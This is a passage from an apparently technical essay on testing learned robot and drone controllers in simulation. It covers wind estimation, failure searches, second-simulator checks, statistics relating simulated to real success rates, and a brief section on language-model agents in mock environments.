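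|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 2.74 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| All five speeds | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

The full system cut the error by 48% and did better in all 225 pairs. The middle column is meant to isolate the value of the wind estimate, which accounts for nearly half of the gain. But in that test, a policy that has learned to rely on the estimate is given an estimate of zero wind, which may be worse than never having had one. A policy trained without an estimate might have learned to infer the wind from the drone's acceleration. The conventional controller is also easy to beat in a steady wind, because it has no term for accumulated error, which is the usual way to correct for a constant push.

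In nominal winds of 13 to 15 metres per second, above the training range of 3 to 12, the conventional controller's average error was 5.19 metres and the policy's was 1.30. The test winds may have been closer to the training winds than the nominal speeds suggest. Nominal speed applies at 10 metres above the ground, and in one of the paper's examples a nominal 6 becomes 9.6 at flight height. At that ratio, the strongest training wind was about 19 metres per second at flight height, and the simulator cut off anything above 20.

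All of these flights took place in the simulator used to train the estimator. If the real drag were 25% higher than the simulated drag, the estimator would probably read a wind of 8 metres per second as about 9, an error more than twice the reported 0.40. That would matter for a weather map but less for holding position, because the policy learned to cancel wind using the same wrong drag, and the two errors would largely offset each other.

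*WAND*, the system for flying among obstacles, avoids the conversion by estimating the acceleration caused by the wind. Its network uses only the last ten readings, which cover a third of a second, so it can follow a gust. With the other system's three-second smoothing, the estimate would have registered little more than half of a sudden change by the end of a 2.5-second gust.

The system subtracts the estimated acceleration from each command to cancel the push. It also passes the estimate to the policy, whose training reward penalised flying too close to obstacles on the downwind side. The required clearance was 0.5 metres plus 0.3 metres for each metre per second squared of estimated push, so the penalty encouraged a wide margin only in strong wind.

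The estimator trained separately on constant wind, gusts and wind that varied as a sine wave, at up to 7.5 metres per second. The team held back mixtures of the three to test the estimator, but included them in the policy's training. The simulated test covered 12 combinations of wind type and strength, with 50 flights in each. In all 12, the full system beat a version that only cancelled the wind's push, by 8.3 percentage points on average. In a fixed layout with a crosswind of 7.5 metres per second, the full system succeeded in all 40 flights, passing the obstacles on one side or the other depending on the wind. The version that only cancelled the push succeeded in 12 of 20 flights with the wind from one side and in none of 20 with the wind from the other.

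Before the test flights, the team used about ten minutes of real flight data to correct the estimator, but not the policy. A pilot flew the drone by hand while cameras tracked it, and the team trained the estimator to predict the acceleration left over after accounting for gravity and thrust. The drone then flew through two cluttered indoor scenes while fans blew air at up to 7.2 metres per second.

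| System | Successful flights out of 20 |
|---|---|
| *WAND* | 18 |
| Cancelling the push only | 13 |
| NavRL, an earlier learned policy | 11 |
| EGO-Planner, a conventional planner | 10 |

If the first two systems were equally good, a gap of at least five flights in either direction would still occur about one time in eight, so the real flights alone can't show whether the policy's use of the estimate helped. The simulated results also suggest that it did, which makes a benefit more likely. The team did not report flights with the uncorrected estimator, so the benefit of the ten minutes of real data is unmeasured. The simulated wind was the same everywhere in each scene. The drone can only sense the air it is already in, so behind a ridge it would meet an eddy before the estimate arrived.

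### When calmer training does better

Matching the training conditions to the real ones is not always best. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compared agents trained and tested in the same noisy game with agents trained in the noise-free version and given the same noisy test. They used 60 variants of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout games. To add noise, they slightly altered the probability of every possible next state, so a ghost might occasionally jump to a distant square. Each comparison averaged 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 games.

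In many of the game variants, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy test than agents trained with it. This is called the indoor training effect, after the idea that a tennis player may learn the strokes faster indoors, out of the wind. The effect also appeared with less artificial changes, such as a Pong opponent that moved differently.

In the noisy game, no policy learned in the calm game can outscore the best possible policy. So where calm training gives better results, the noisy-trained agents have not found the best policy, and calm training helps by making learning easier. The length of training and the learning method therefore matter. Most of the experiments used simple methods that store a value for every situation, and Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning, which is used to train drones, or to real environments.

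They also looked at which combinations of situation and action each agent had tried. Calm training tended to give better results when both agents had explored similar combinations, and worse results when their exploration differed. MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025) quotes Bono's example of a player who practises only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outside. The evidence that similar exploration matters is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the paper also reports a correlation that, by the paper's own definitions, points the other way.

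A hovering racing drone with thrust to spare probably encounters much the same states in calm and windy training, so calm training might do no harm. A drone that trains in still air near a ridge never has to recover from a ten-degree lean with rock a metre away, so its training misses states it could meet in wind. Huang's light drone crashed least after still-air training, which is weak evidence that the effect may extend to drones. An engineer can check by training one extra copy of the policy in still air and flying it in the windy test alongside the others.

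## Searching for failures and testing in a second simulator

A policy that scores well on held-out seeds and in several winds can still have weaknesses that don't show up in its average score. Before the first real trial, an engineer can search for terrain or wind that makes the policy fail, run it in a different physics simulator, and test each setting beyond its training range. These tests require only computing time and setup work.

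### What an average score hides

Suppose that one simulated flight in a thousand has a gust that hits the drone just as it clears a ridge, and that the policy always crashes when this happens. The chance that a test of 500 random episodes never includes the gust is 0.999 to the power 500, or 61%. Otherwise the gust usually appears once, and the single crash in a score of 99.8% could be dismissed as bad luck. An engineer would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the crash at least once. If such gusts are as common outdoors, a drone that makes 20 flights a day will meet one about every seven weeks.

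### How a failure search works

A failure search spends its flights near the dangerous conditions. The engineer writes the conditions as a list of variables, which for a gust might be its peak speed, its length, its direction and the point on the route where it arrives. The engineer also needs a score for how close the policy came to failing. The drone's smallest distance from the rock is more useful than a record of crashes, because a near miss tells the program which gusts to try next. The search looks for

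$$x^*=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;c(\pi,x)$$

where $c(\pi,x)$ is the smallest clearance of policy $\pi$ in a flight with settings $x$, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of settings that could occur in reality. A simple program flies through 100 random gusts, keeps the ten that left the least clearance, changes them slightly at random, and repeats.

Without the limits in $\mathcal{X}$, the search would settle on hurricane-force wind. The drone's thrust is little help in setting these limits, because if the 2.59 kg drone can produce thrust of twice its weight, it could in principle hold position in a steady hurricane-force wind of 43 metres per second. The limits on gusts therefore have to come from weather records.

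*Adaptive stress testing* also accounts for how likely each disturbance is. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a search for the most probable failures, given an assumed distribution of disturbances. If the wind changes by an independent, normally distributed amount at each step, three changes of two standard deviations in a row are about seven times as likely as one change of four standard deviations and two of zero. When both sequences crash the drone, the method favors the first.

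Disturbances that unfold over time can combine in too many ways to search by simple trial and error, so researchers often train a second policy to cause failures. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this to controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The attacking policy lost a point for every step the robot stayed up. Without limits, it tended to switch rapidly between extremes, so the researchers capped the size of its attacks and penalised abrupt changes. Even then, a sequence of small disturbances made the robot fall on flat ground while it was running a controller that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The team also demonstrated attacks on a real robot, but left out the pushes because they could control those only in simulation.

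Some searches find smaller effects. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) compared random errors in an aircraft's aerodynamics with errors chosen by an adversary, over 1,000 trials each. The learned controller's average distance from its path was 2.29 metres with random errors and 2.77 metres with the adversary's.

### Searching for difficult terrain

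An early method searched for terrain that seemed difficult regardless of the controller. Zhang and Yang (2022), in *Generating a Terrain-Robustness Benchmark for Legged Locomotion*, trained a network to turn a few chosen peaks and pits into a heightmap that resembled American elevation data. A second network then learned where to put the peaks and pits through *active learning*, in which the program chooses which examples to score next. The score combined steepness, edges and roughness. Ordinary samples scored between 0.02 and 0.05, while the trained network reached 0.08 after a few hundred samples.

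Each 0.01 added to a terrain's score made it about 30 times as likely to appear under the reward, so the network produced many different hard terrains instead of only the hardest one. But the score measures how bad the footing looks, and a particular robot might manage steep ground well and trip on something milder. The heightmaps also came from map points about 30 metres apart, with the spacing shrunk to 2.5 centimetres, which assumes that a small patch of ground looks like a scaled-down landscape.

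Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, searched for terrain on which a specific controller failed. Each terrain was 16 metres long and consisted of eight bumps or hollows up to 25 centimetres high or deep. Eight numbers described the position, width, steepness, rotation and height of each bump or hollow, for a total of 64 variables.

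The program ran the robot over each terrain 20 times and added up penalties for straying from the commanded speed or direction, stumbling and landing hard. It then sorted the terrains by their mix of penalties and by whether the robot's body hit the ground, and kept the worst terrain of each kind. This stopped the search from returning hundreds of versions of the same failure. The score also favoured terrains on which the robot failed consistently.

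For Cassie, a two-legged robot, the search simulated 4 million crossings in about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards and kept 930 terrains. One showed that the robot veered to the side on a narrow platform only when it was a particular width, a failure that a test on hand-made terrain could easily have missed.

The researchers then continued training the controller in different ways. The table shows the share of simulated runs in which the robot's body didn't hit anything.

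| Test terrain | Cassie, further training on hand-made terrain | Cassie, half on searched terrain | ANYmal, further training on hand-made terrain | ANYmal, half on searched terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 99.7% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Random, with bumps at full height | 92.8% | 99.0% | 86.5% | 97.6% |
| Found by the search | 74.3% | 95.7% | 59.8% | 91.4% |

A test on hand-made terrain alone would have suggested that Cassie almost never fell. The search chose the terrains behind the 74.3% for their difficulty, so that figure does not estimate how often Cassie would stay up outdoors. The measure also counts a robot that gets stuck as a success, so it may overstate how well both robots did.

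### Impossible terrain and false failures

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee passable or realistic terrain, so some failures may occur on ground that no robot could cross, which wouldn't be the policy's fault. However, the retrained Cassie kept its body off the ground in 95.7% of runs on searched terrains it had not trained on, so most of those terrains were survivable.

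In *Assessing Evolutionary Terrain Generation Methods for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Howard, Kannemeyer and colleagues (2022) filtered out impossible terrain during the search. Their program grouped terrains by roughness and similar measures, kept the easiest in each group, and then checked whether any of those were still impassable. They also found that a generator trained on real terrain covered the smallest part of the range of shapes they measured. Such a generator keeps the search realistic but may prevent it from reaching unusual shapes that do exist.

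The simulator can also cause a failure. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports that in simulated tests of robot arms, the arm often put an object in the right place and the simulator then threw it out of place, because a fixed threshold had triggered a false contact. The researchers' tool replays the episode exactly and then changes one simulation parameter. An engineer can do the same with any failure a search finds. If a crash disappears when the time step is halved, the simulator probably caused it.

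It also helps to find the smallest change that removes the failure. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* describes a drone that mishandled a pilot's request to take over during take-off. The drone failed every time if the request came within a second, 65% of the time if it came between one and five seconds, and never after that. Further tests showed that timing was only a proxy for the autopilot's mode. The drone failed whenever the autopilot was still in its initial take-off mode and never after it had left that mode, so the developers know what to fix.

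Retraining on failures can help a lot. Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, recorded where a four-legged robot usually stopped and what the ground looked like there, then had a language model write new training terrain to match. They tested the robot on simulated courses built from scans of real construction sites, which they had kept out of training. Its success rate on a medium course was 85.8%, compared with 28.4% for the strongest earlier method.

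A policy retrained to fix known failures needs a new search for others. Shi and colleagues first let their attacker push a simple walking controller to one side only, and retrained the controller until it withstood the pushes. When they trained a new attacker that could push both ways, it toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first attacker could not.

### Running the policy in a second simulator

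A simulator's errors affect every search run inside it, and a policy may depend on those errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how agents trained to play hide-and-seek learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the game. The trick would probably fail in a simulator that calculates contact differently. Huang's comparison of five winds could not detect this kind of dependence, because every policy flew in the same simulator.

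In a second-simulator test, researchers freeze the policy and run it in another program, matching masses, friction and motor settings as closely as possible. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to copy 14 recorded movements in three physics programs, then tested it in those and in a fourth, MuJoCo. A run failed if the average distance between the robot's body and the recording exceeded half a metre at any moment.

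| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | IsaacSim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Each policy was nearly perfect in the simulator it trained in and much worse in the others. The policies in this table trained without randomised physical settings, which probably made them more fragile than most. Training in all three simulators at once raised the MuJoCo score to 56%, only six percentage points above the policy trained in IsaacGym alone, and the scores appear to come from about ten runs per movement.

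A policy's success in one new simulator is also weak evidence that it will succeed in another. On one movement, a policy trained in IsaacGym and IsaacSim succeeded in every Genesis run but in only 10% of MuJoCo runs.

Other policies transfer with little loss. In *UniLab* (2026), policies for walking, dancing and a wall flip kept a 100% success rate when moved between two simulators in either direction. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) reports that a humanoid completed 94.0% of terrain trials in one simulator and 4.9 percentage points fewer in MuJoCo.

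A large drop in the second simulator shows that the policy depends on something the two simulators do differently, but not which simulator is closer to reality. Lei and colleagues ran policies trained in several simulators with randomised settings on the physical G1 and report that all of them worked. They give no trial counts and report no real runs of the single-simulator policies, so it is unclear whether a MuJoCo score of 4% correctly predicted poor performance on the real robot.

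The engineer should first check that the second simulator is sound by running a policy that is known to work on the real machine. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) did this with a MuJoCo model of an ANYmal robot. An existing policy walked in it with a speed error of 0.069 metres per second, close to the 0.072 in the recorded data. This gave the researchers reason to take it seriously when policies trained in their own learned simulators fell over or stood still in the MuJoCo model.

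A second simulator is most useful when it includes physics that the first one lacks. *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026) trained a wheeled robot to park in a simple simulator that left out how its motors respond. The robot succeeded in up to 100% of runs in that simulator, but in a more detailed one it got within 15 centimetres of its target in 45% of runs and within 10 centimetres in 25%. *WFCRL* did the same kind of test for airflow by transferring policies from steady to moving wakes.

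Testing in a second simulator can't reveal an effect that both simulators leave out. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that training often leaves out soft ground because simulating it takes a lot of computation. A policy can pass in four simulators with rigid floors and still fall on a lawn. Lei and colleagues' proof that mixing simulators narrows the gap to reality has the same weakness, because it assumes that some mixture is closer to the real world than any single simulator is.

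The engineer can get around this by adding the missing effect to the second simulator. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested policies in MuJoCo with soft ground and with extra joint stiffness, both absent from training. With the stiffer joints, a humanoid trained with ordinary domain randomisation did not move forward. One trained with disturbances to its joint torques reached 0.36 metres per second, less than half the commanded speed.

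### Stretching settings beyond the training range

A policy may also be close to its limits in the simulator it trained in. To test this with Digit, a two-legged robot, *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* extended the terrain settings by a stated 20%. The policy kept a high success rate on hills and squared steps and did slightly worse on slopes and stairs.

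This test went only slightly beyond the training terrain. In the paper's list of settings, the tallest stair rises from 25 to 27.5 centimetres and the steepest slope from 0.20 to 0.22 radians, an increase of 10% in each case. Stair heights are normally distributed with a mean of 15 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. If the program used the same distribution and redrew any value outside the new limits, only about 7% of the staircases were taller than any in training, and about 4% of the slopes were steeper. An average over all the test terrains is therefore a poor measure of performance on terrain more extreme than in training. Testing at fixed values would be better, such as 200 runs with stairs of exactly 27.5 centimetres and 200 at 30.

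A small increase in bump height can sharply reduce performance. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), a robot that had learned to roll on flat ground rolled stably over bumps of up to 1 centimetre, succeeded about a quarter of the time at 1.25 to 1.5 centimetres, and failed above that. Tests limited to bumps of 1 centimetre or less would have missed these failures.

A policy's limits are clearest on a graph of its success rate against the simulator setting, with the training range shaded. The engineer extends the range of settings until the policy clearly fails, then adds more points where the curve drops. With 200 runs per point, a success rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus four percentage points.

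One graph per setting is enough only if the settings act independently. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) explains that when they interact, only a test of combinations shows where the policy fails. For the drone, suppose training covered winds of up to 10 metres per second and ridges of up to 100 metres, and the simulator lets the ridges shape the wind. The success rates might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

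| Ridge height | Wind 6 m/s | Wind 10 m/s | Wind 12 m/s | Wind 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 98% | 97% | 93% | 80% |
| 100 m | 97% | 95% | 84% | 45% |
| 120 m | 96% | 88% | 52% | 10% |

Raising only the wind from 6 to 12 metres per second over a 60-metre ridge lowers performance by five points, and raising only the ridge to 120 metres lowers it by two. Raising both lowers it by 46. The two settings interact because a higher ridge speeds up the wind more. By the rough estimate used earlier for a layer of air 400 metres deep, a wind of 12 metres per second reaches 14 over the lower ridge and 17 over the higher one.

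The stunt-driving study lists six settings with two to four values each, which would make 1,152 combinations in a full grid. To avoid testing every combination, *ROBOGATE* (2026), which tests robot arms across eight settings, samples in two stages and concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. The stunt-driving study's grid also includes settings that should not affect the manoeuvre, such as the time of day. If one of those changes the result, the test set-up is faulty.

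The drone's engineer could say from the invented table that, in this simulator, the policy becomes unreliable in winds of 12 metres per second over ridges of 120 metres. How many flights that would affect in a year depends on the local wind, the chosen routes, and whether the real drone starts to fail at the same point.

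## Measuring whether simulated results predict real ones

Researchers have to fly the real drone to find out whether it starts to fail at the same wind speeds and ridge heights as the simulated one. In a *paired test*, several policies each attempt the same tasks in simulation and in reality, and the researchers compare the two sets of scores.

Simulated and real tests need the same starting points, goals and scoring rules. Otherwise, a difference in their results could come from the tasks and not from the simulator. Nobody can repeat the same outdoor wind, so a paired test of a drone needs either a machine that makes the wind or enough flights for differences in the wind to average out.

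### Three measures of agreement

Suppose four policies each fly the same course in simulation and in reality (the scores are invented).

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rank | Simulated rank | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 0.20 |

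The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each policy's real score $R_i$ is plotted against its simulated score $S_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(S_i-\bar S)^2\;\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages, which are 0.75 for simulation and 0.625 for reality. The numerator is 0.135 and the two sums in the denominator are 0.105 and 0.1875, so $r$ is about 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

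The *rank correlation*, also called Spearman's, applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the scores. When there are no ties it simplifies to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks and $N$ is the number of policies. B and C each differ by one place, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A rank correlation treats every swap of neighbours alike, although swapping two nearly equal policies does little harm. *Mean maximum rank violation* weights each mistake by what it would cost in reality:

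$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The term in bold is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real scores among the pairs in the wrong order, then averages these values over all policies, so 0 is perfect. B and C are in the wrong order and their real scores differ by 0.1, so the four values are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the average is 0.05. Despite the correlation of 0.96, an engineer using the simulator to choose between B and C would pick the one whose real success rate is ten percentage points lower.

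The simulated scores in the table are also 0.125 too high on average, and none of the three measures reflects this. A simulator that halved every real score would give 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15. Both correlations would be 1 and the rank violation 0, but the simulator would predict that the best policy fails more than half the time. A paired test should therefore also report the average gap between simulated and real scores.

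An engineer can use the paired scores to correct the simulator's predictions. The best-fit line through the four pairs predicts a real score of 0.75 for a simulated score of 0.85. But the line misses policy C's real score by 0.09, and there is no reason to trust it for a policy that flies very differently from these four.

### Choosing the policies

Policies with similar success rates make a poor test of a simulator. Suppose the simulator is perfect and each policy gets 20 real runs. For the four policies in the table, luck in the real runs would lower the Pearson correlation only to about 0.9. If their true success rates were instead 66%, 62%, 58% and 54%, the correlation would typically be around 0.4, and the engineer might wrongly blame the simulator.

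Adding a very bad policy is a poor remedy. Suppose a simulator ranks those four policies in reverse order, scoring them 54%, 58%, 62% and 66%. The Pearson correlation is −1. Adding a policy that always fails in both simulation and reality raises it to 0.95, although the simulator still misorders every pair of the original four. The rank correlation rises only to 0. The policies should therefore cover the range evenly, with several near the level that someone might deploy.

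The policies should also differ in design, because a simulator's errors may favour one kind of policy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared policies across several tasks and across versions saved at different stages of training. Saved versions easily provide a range of scores, but versions of a single policy probably behave similarly. For the drone, a better set would include a policy trained in still air, one trained in gusts, one that estimates the wind, one that flies high above the ridges and a conventional controller.

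### The first correlation study

Kadian and colleagues introduced this way of judging simulators. They used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which had to drive to given points among cardboard obstacles in a room 6.5 by 10 metres. They arranged the obstacles in three layouts and scanned each with a 3D camera to build a simulated copy. They tested nine navigation models, which differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used to train them so that their scores would span a wide range. Each model drove five routes per layout, three times each, both in the real room and in simulation, making 810 runs in total. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated runs took under a minute.

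With the original settings, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The correlation between the two was 0.18 because the simulated rates hardly varied. A second score, which also rewards short paths, had a correlation of 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models were ranked in the wrong order.

The researchers then tried 22 settings without retraining the models. They switched wall-sliding on or off and varied the random error in the robot's movements over 11 levels. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation for the path score to 0.875 and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five.

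The simulated path scores still did not match the real ones. Averaging the published figures for the nine models gives 0.57 in reality, 0.67 in the original simulator and 0.52 in the adjusted one. The new settings ranked the models more accurately, but changed an overestimate of about 0.10 to an underestimate of about 0.05.

Real robots move with some error, so setting the simulated movement error to zero is unrealistic. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of movement errors may not have matched the real ones. They also chose the settings using the same nine models and three layouts on which they report the improved correlation, so the correlation would probably be lower for new models in a new room. Deleting 5% of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces in the simulator cut the correlation by 23%, so coarse terrain maps may also make simulated results less predictive.

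### Why robot-arm studies disagree

Most recent paired tests concern robot arms, especially policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The results vary widely. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, report weak agreement between simulated and real results, while Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, and Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldComposer*, report strong agreement. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares three simulators and reports intermediate agreement.

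| Study | Policies | Tasks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* | 9 | Different sets, 6 in common | Rank correlation 0.18 to 0.58 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 9, matched | Rank correlation 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 5 types | 7, in copies of the real scenes | Pearson 0.91 |
| Lu and colleagues | 4 | 3, in copies of the real scene | Pearson 0.91 |

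The tasks explain part of the spread. Recalculating the correlations from the toolkit paper's full tables of simulated and real results gives 0.58 when models are ranked by success rate and 0.18 when they are ranked by how far they got through each task. But the two tables cover different sets of tasks, so a model could change rank because it is better at one set, even if the simulator is accurate. On the six shared tasks, the models generally got less far in reality than in simulation. The losses were largest in tasks that need precise alignment, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes, and smaller for some models when stacking bowls.

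The correlation between simulated and real results also depends on which policies are tested. In the toolkit paper, the best model succeeded in 17% of real runs and the other eight in less than 5%. These percentages are consistent with about 170 runs per model, which would mean that second and seventh place differed by only five successes. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.71 for all nine models and 0.19 without the best one. Ranawaka and colleagues avoided such low scores by testing unadapted policies on four easier tasks and reserving the three harder tasks for policies trained on 50 real demonstrations of each.

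One group of researchers built each simulated scene from a video of the real one. With the same unadapted policies, the average Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was more than 0.59 lower in a rival simulator. A little training in the simulator can improve agreement, because unfamiliar images alone may make a policy fail. In *A Practical Recipe*, ten simulated demonstrations per task gave the best agreement overall. After twenty, the simulator was worse at showing which changes in conditions would hurt a policy most, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks.

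A single correlation can also hide large differences between conditions. One simulator in *A Practical Recipe* had a rank correlation of 1 across the five policies when the researchers reworded the instructions, but 0 when they changed the lighting and image quality. The paper therefore also compares which changes hurt the policies most in simulation and in reality. In reality, unfamiliar objects hurt them most, followed by rearranged layouts. One simulator reproduced that order, but in another, new layouts were by far the worst problem, so an engineer relying on it would fix layouts before unfamiliar objects.

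Lu and colleagues' results show how errors in success rates can cancel in an average. They tested four learning methods on three tasks, at four levels of unfamiliarity. At every level, the methods ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality, except for one tie in simulation. For each task, the table averages all 16 combinations of method and level.

| Task | Simulated success | Real success | Overstated by |
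|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 46.6% | 27.5% | 19 points |
| Opening a microwave | 58.5% | 71.3% | −13 points |
| Setting tableware | 56.4% | 58.4% | −2 points |
| All three | 53.8% | 52.4% | 1 point |

The simulator gets the overall average almost exactly right, but it makes cloth folding look far easier than it is. Soft materials are hard to simulate, just as soft ground is. The simulated policies also appear to have learned from 100 demonstrations per task and the real ones from 50, so each pair probably consists of two policies trained with the same method, rather than one policy run in both settings. The 0.91 therefore measures how well the simulator ranks learning methods, not how well it ranks the individual trained policies someone might deploy.

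### Terrain and wind

Paired tests of several policies are very rare for rough terrain, and there appears to be no complete one for flight in wind. *ViSiR-Parkour* comes close, running two versions of its policy on physical courses, but it scored them on different courses in simulation. *WAND* also comes close. In both simulated and real flights, its full system beat the version that only cancels the wind's push, but the simulated and real flights used different layouts and winds, and two systems are too few for a correlation.

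Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested rankings of walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid on built terrain, with obstacles such as foam pads and baseballs on the floor. Late in training, a policy's reward stops rising and fluctuates around a steady level, leaving engineers with many saved versions that score about the same. They usually choose among these by trial and error on the robot. Khor and Weng found that the plain simulated score was a poor guide to which version would do best.

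They propose ranking policies by a pessimistic score instead. Let $q(s)$ be the share of simulated time the robot spends in state $s$, and $\psi(s)$ its score there. The method looks for the least favourable other way of dividing the time, $\rho(s)$, that stays close to the simulated one:

$$\min_{\rho}\sum_s\psi(s)\rho(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s\frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)}-1\le k$$

For small $k$, the result is the simulated average minus $\sqrt{k}$ times the standard deviation of the score. With $k=0.1$, a policy that averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.30 gets about 0.71. A steadier policy that averages 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gets about 0.75, so it ranks higher.

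Khor and Weng report that the pessimistic score predicted the real ranking more reliably than the plain one. They also offer a proof that it is always at least as good, but that cannot be true in general, because if the simulator were exact, the first policy in the example would be better and the pessimistic score would still rank it second. The support for the method therefore comes from the laboratory tests, which used one type of robot.

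For wind, the most practical test rig is a set of fans, because a simulator can copy them. Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, model the air from each fan as a jet that slows and spreads with distance:

$$u(x,r)=u_0\,\frac{x_0}{x_0+x}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma(x)^2}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=0.10+0.18x$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the fan in metres, $r$ is the distance from the centre of the jet, $u_0$ is the speed at the fan, and $x_0$ is 0.2 metres. If air leaves the fan at 10 metres per second, its speed one metre away is 1.7 metres per second at the centre of the jet and about 1.0 at 28 centimetres off centre. The simulator adds turbulence and short gusts, drawing their settings from ranges slightly wider than those the team measured from real fans.

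The policy trained with one gate and one fan, then flew a real 50-gram drone through courses with up to six gates and four fans. Across 80 real experiments, a system with a low-level controller that reacts to measured accelerations succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 36.0% for a system with a conventional one. This is good evidence that the first system is better in fan-made wind, but checking whether the simulator would have ranked the two correctly would require simulated scores on copies of the same courses.

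Fan tests are harder for small drones than their wind speeds suggest. The drag figure in the *GustPilot* simulator implies that the top fan speed of 3.5 metres per second exerts a force equal to 18% of the 50-gram drone's weight, so the drone must lean about ten degrees to hold its position. The 2.59 kg drone would need a wind of about 14 metres per second to lean as far.

The jets are much smaller than outdoor gusts, though. The 20-metre gust that pushed the hovering drone a metre and a half off position would not fit in a laboratory. A bank of fans could imitate its effect on a hovering drone by raising the wind from 8 to 14 metres per second and lowering it again within 2.5 seconds, but it could not reproduce the airflow around a ridge. To check simulated results there, a team could fly several policies outdoors, record the wind with masts during each flight, and rerun each flight in the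 simulator with the recorded wind. The simulated wind would only approximate the real wind, because a few masts cannot measure it everywhere along the route.

### Software agents

Developers often test software agents built on language models in mock environments before connecting them to real services, which raises the same question. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the robotics definition of the performance gap to these agents and traces it to differences in what the agent observes, the actions it can take, how the environment responds and what counts as success. For example, a mock service may always answer at once, while a real one sometimes times out. In the paper's main example, users write in Chinese instead of English, and models often choose the right tool but fill in its settings in Chinese, which the tool cannot read. GPT-5's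 error rate rises from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. Across the five models in the paper's table, the rank correlation between English and Chinese error rates is only 0.2, and GPT-5 ranks fourth in English but first in Chinese. Both sets of figures come from benchmarks, so this is not a true paired test of simulated against real results. Still, a developer who tested only in English could choose the wrong model for Chinese-speaking users.

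## Real trials: how many are needed and where their result applies

Outdoor flights are slow and depend on the weather, so a team may have only 20 to compare with 10,000 simulated ones. Twenty flights give a rough estimate of the success rate, and that estimate applies only to conditions like those the team flew in.

### What twenty flights support

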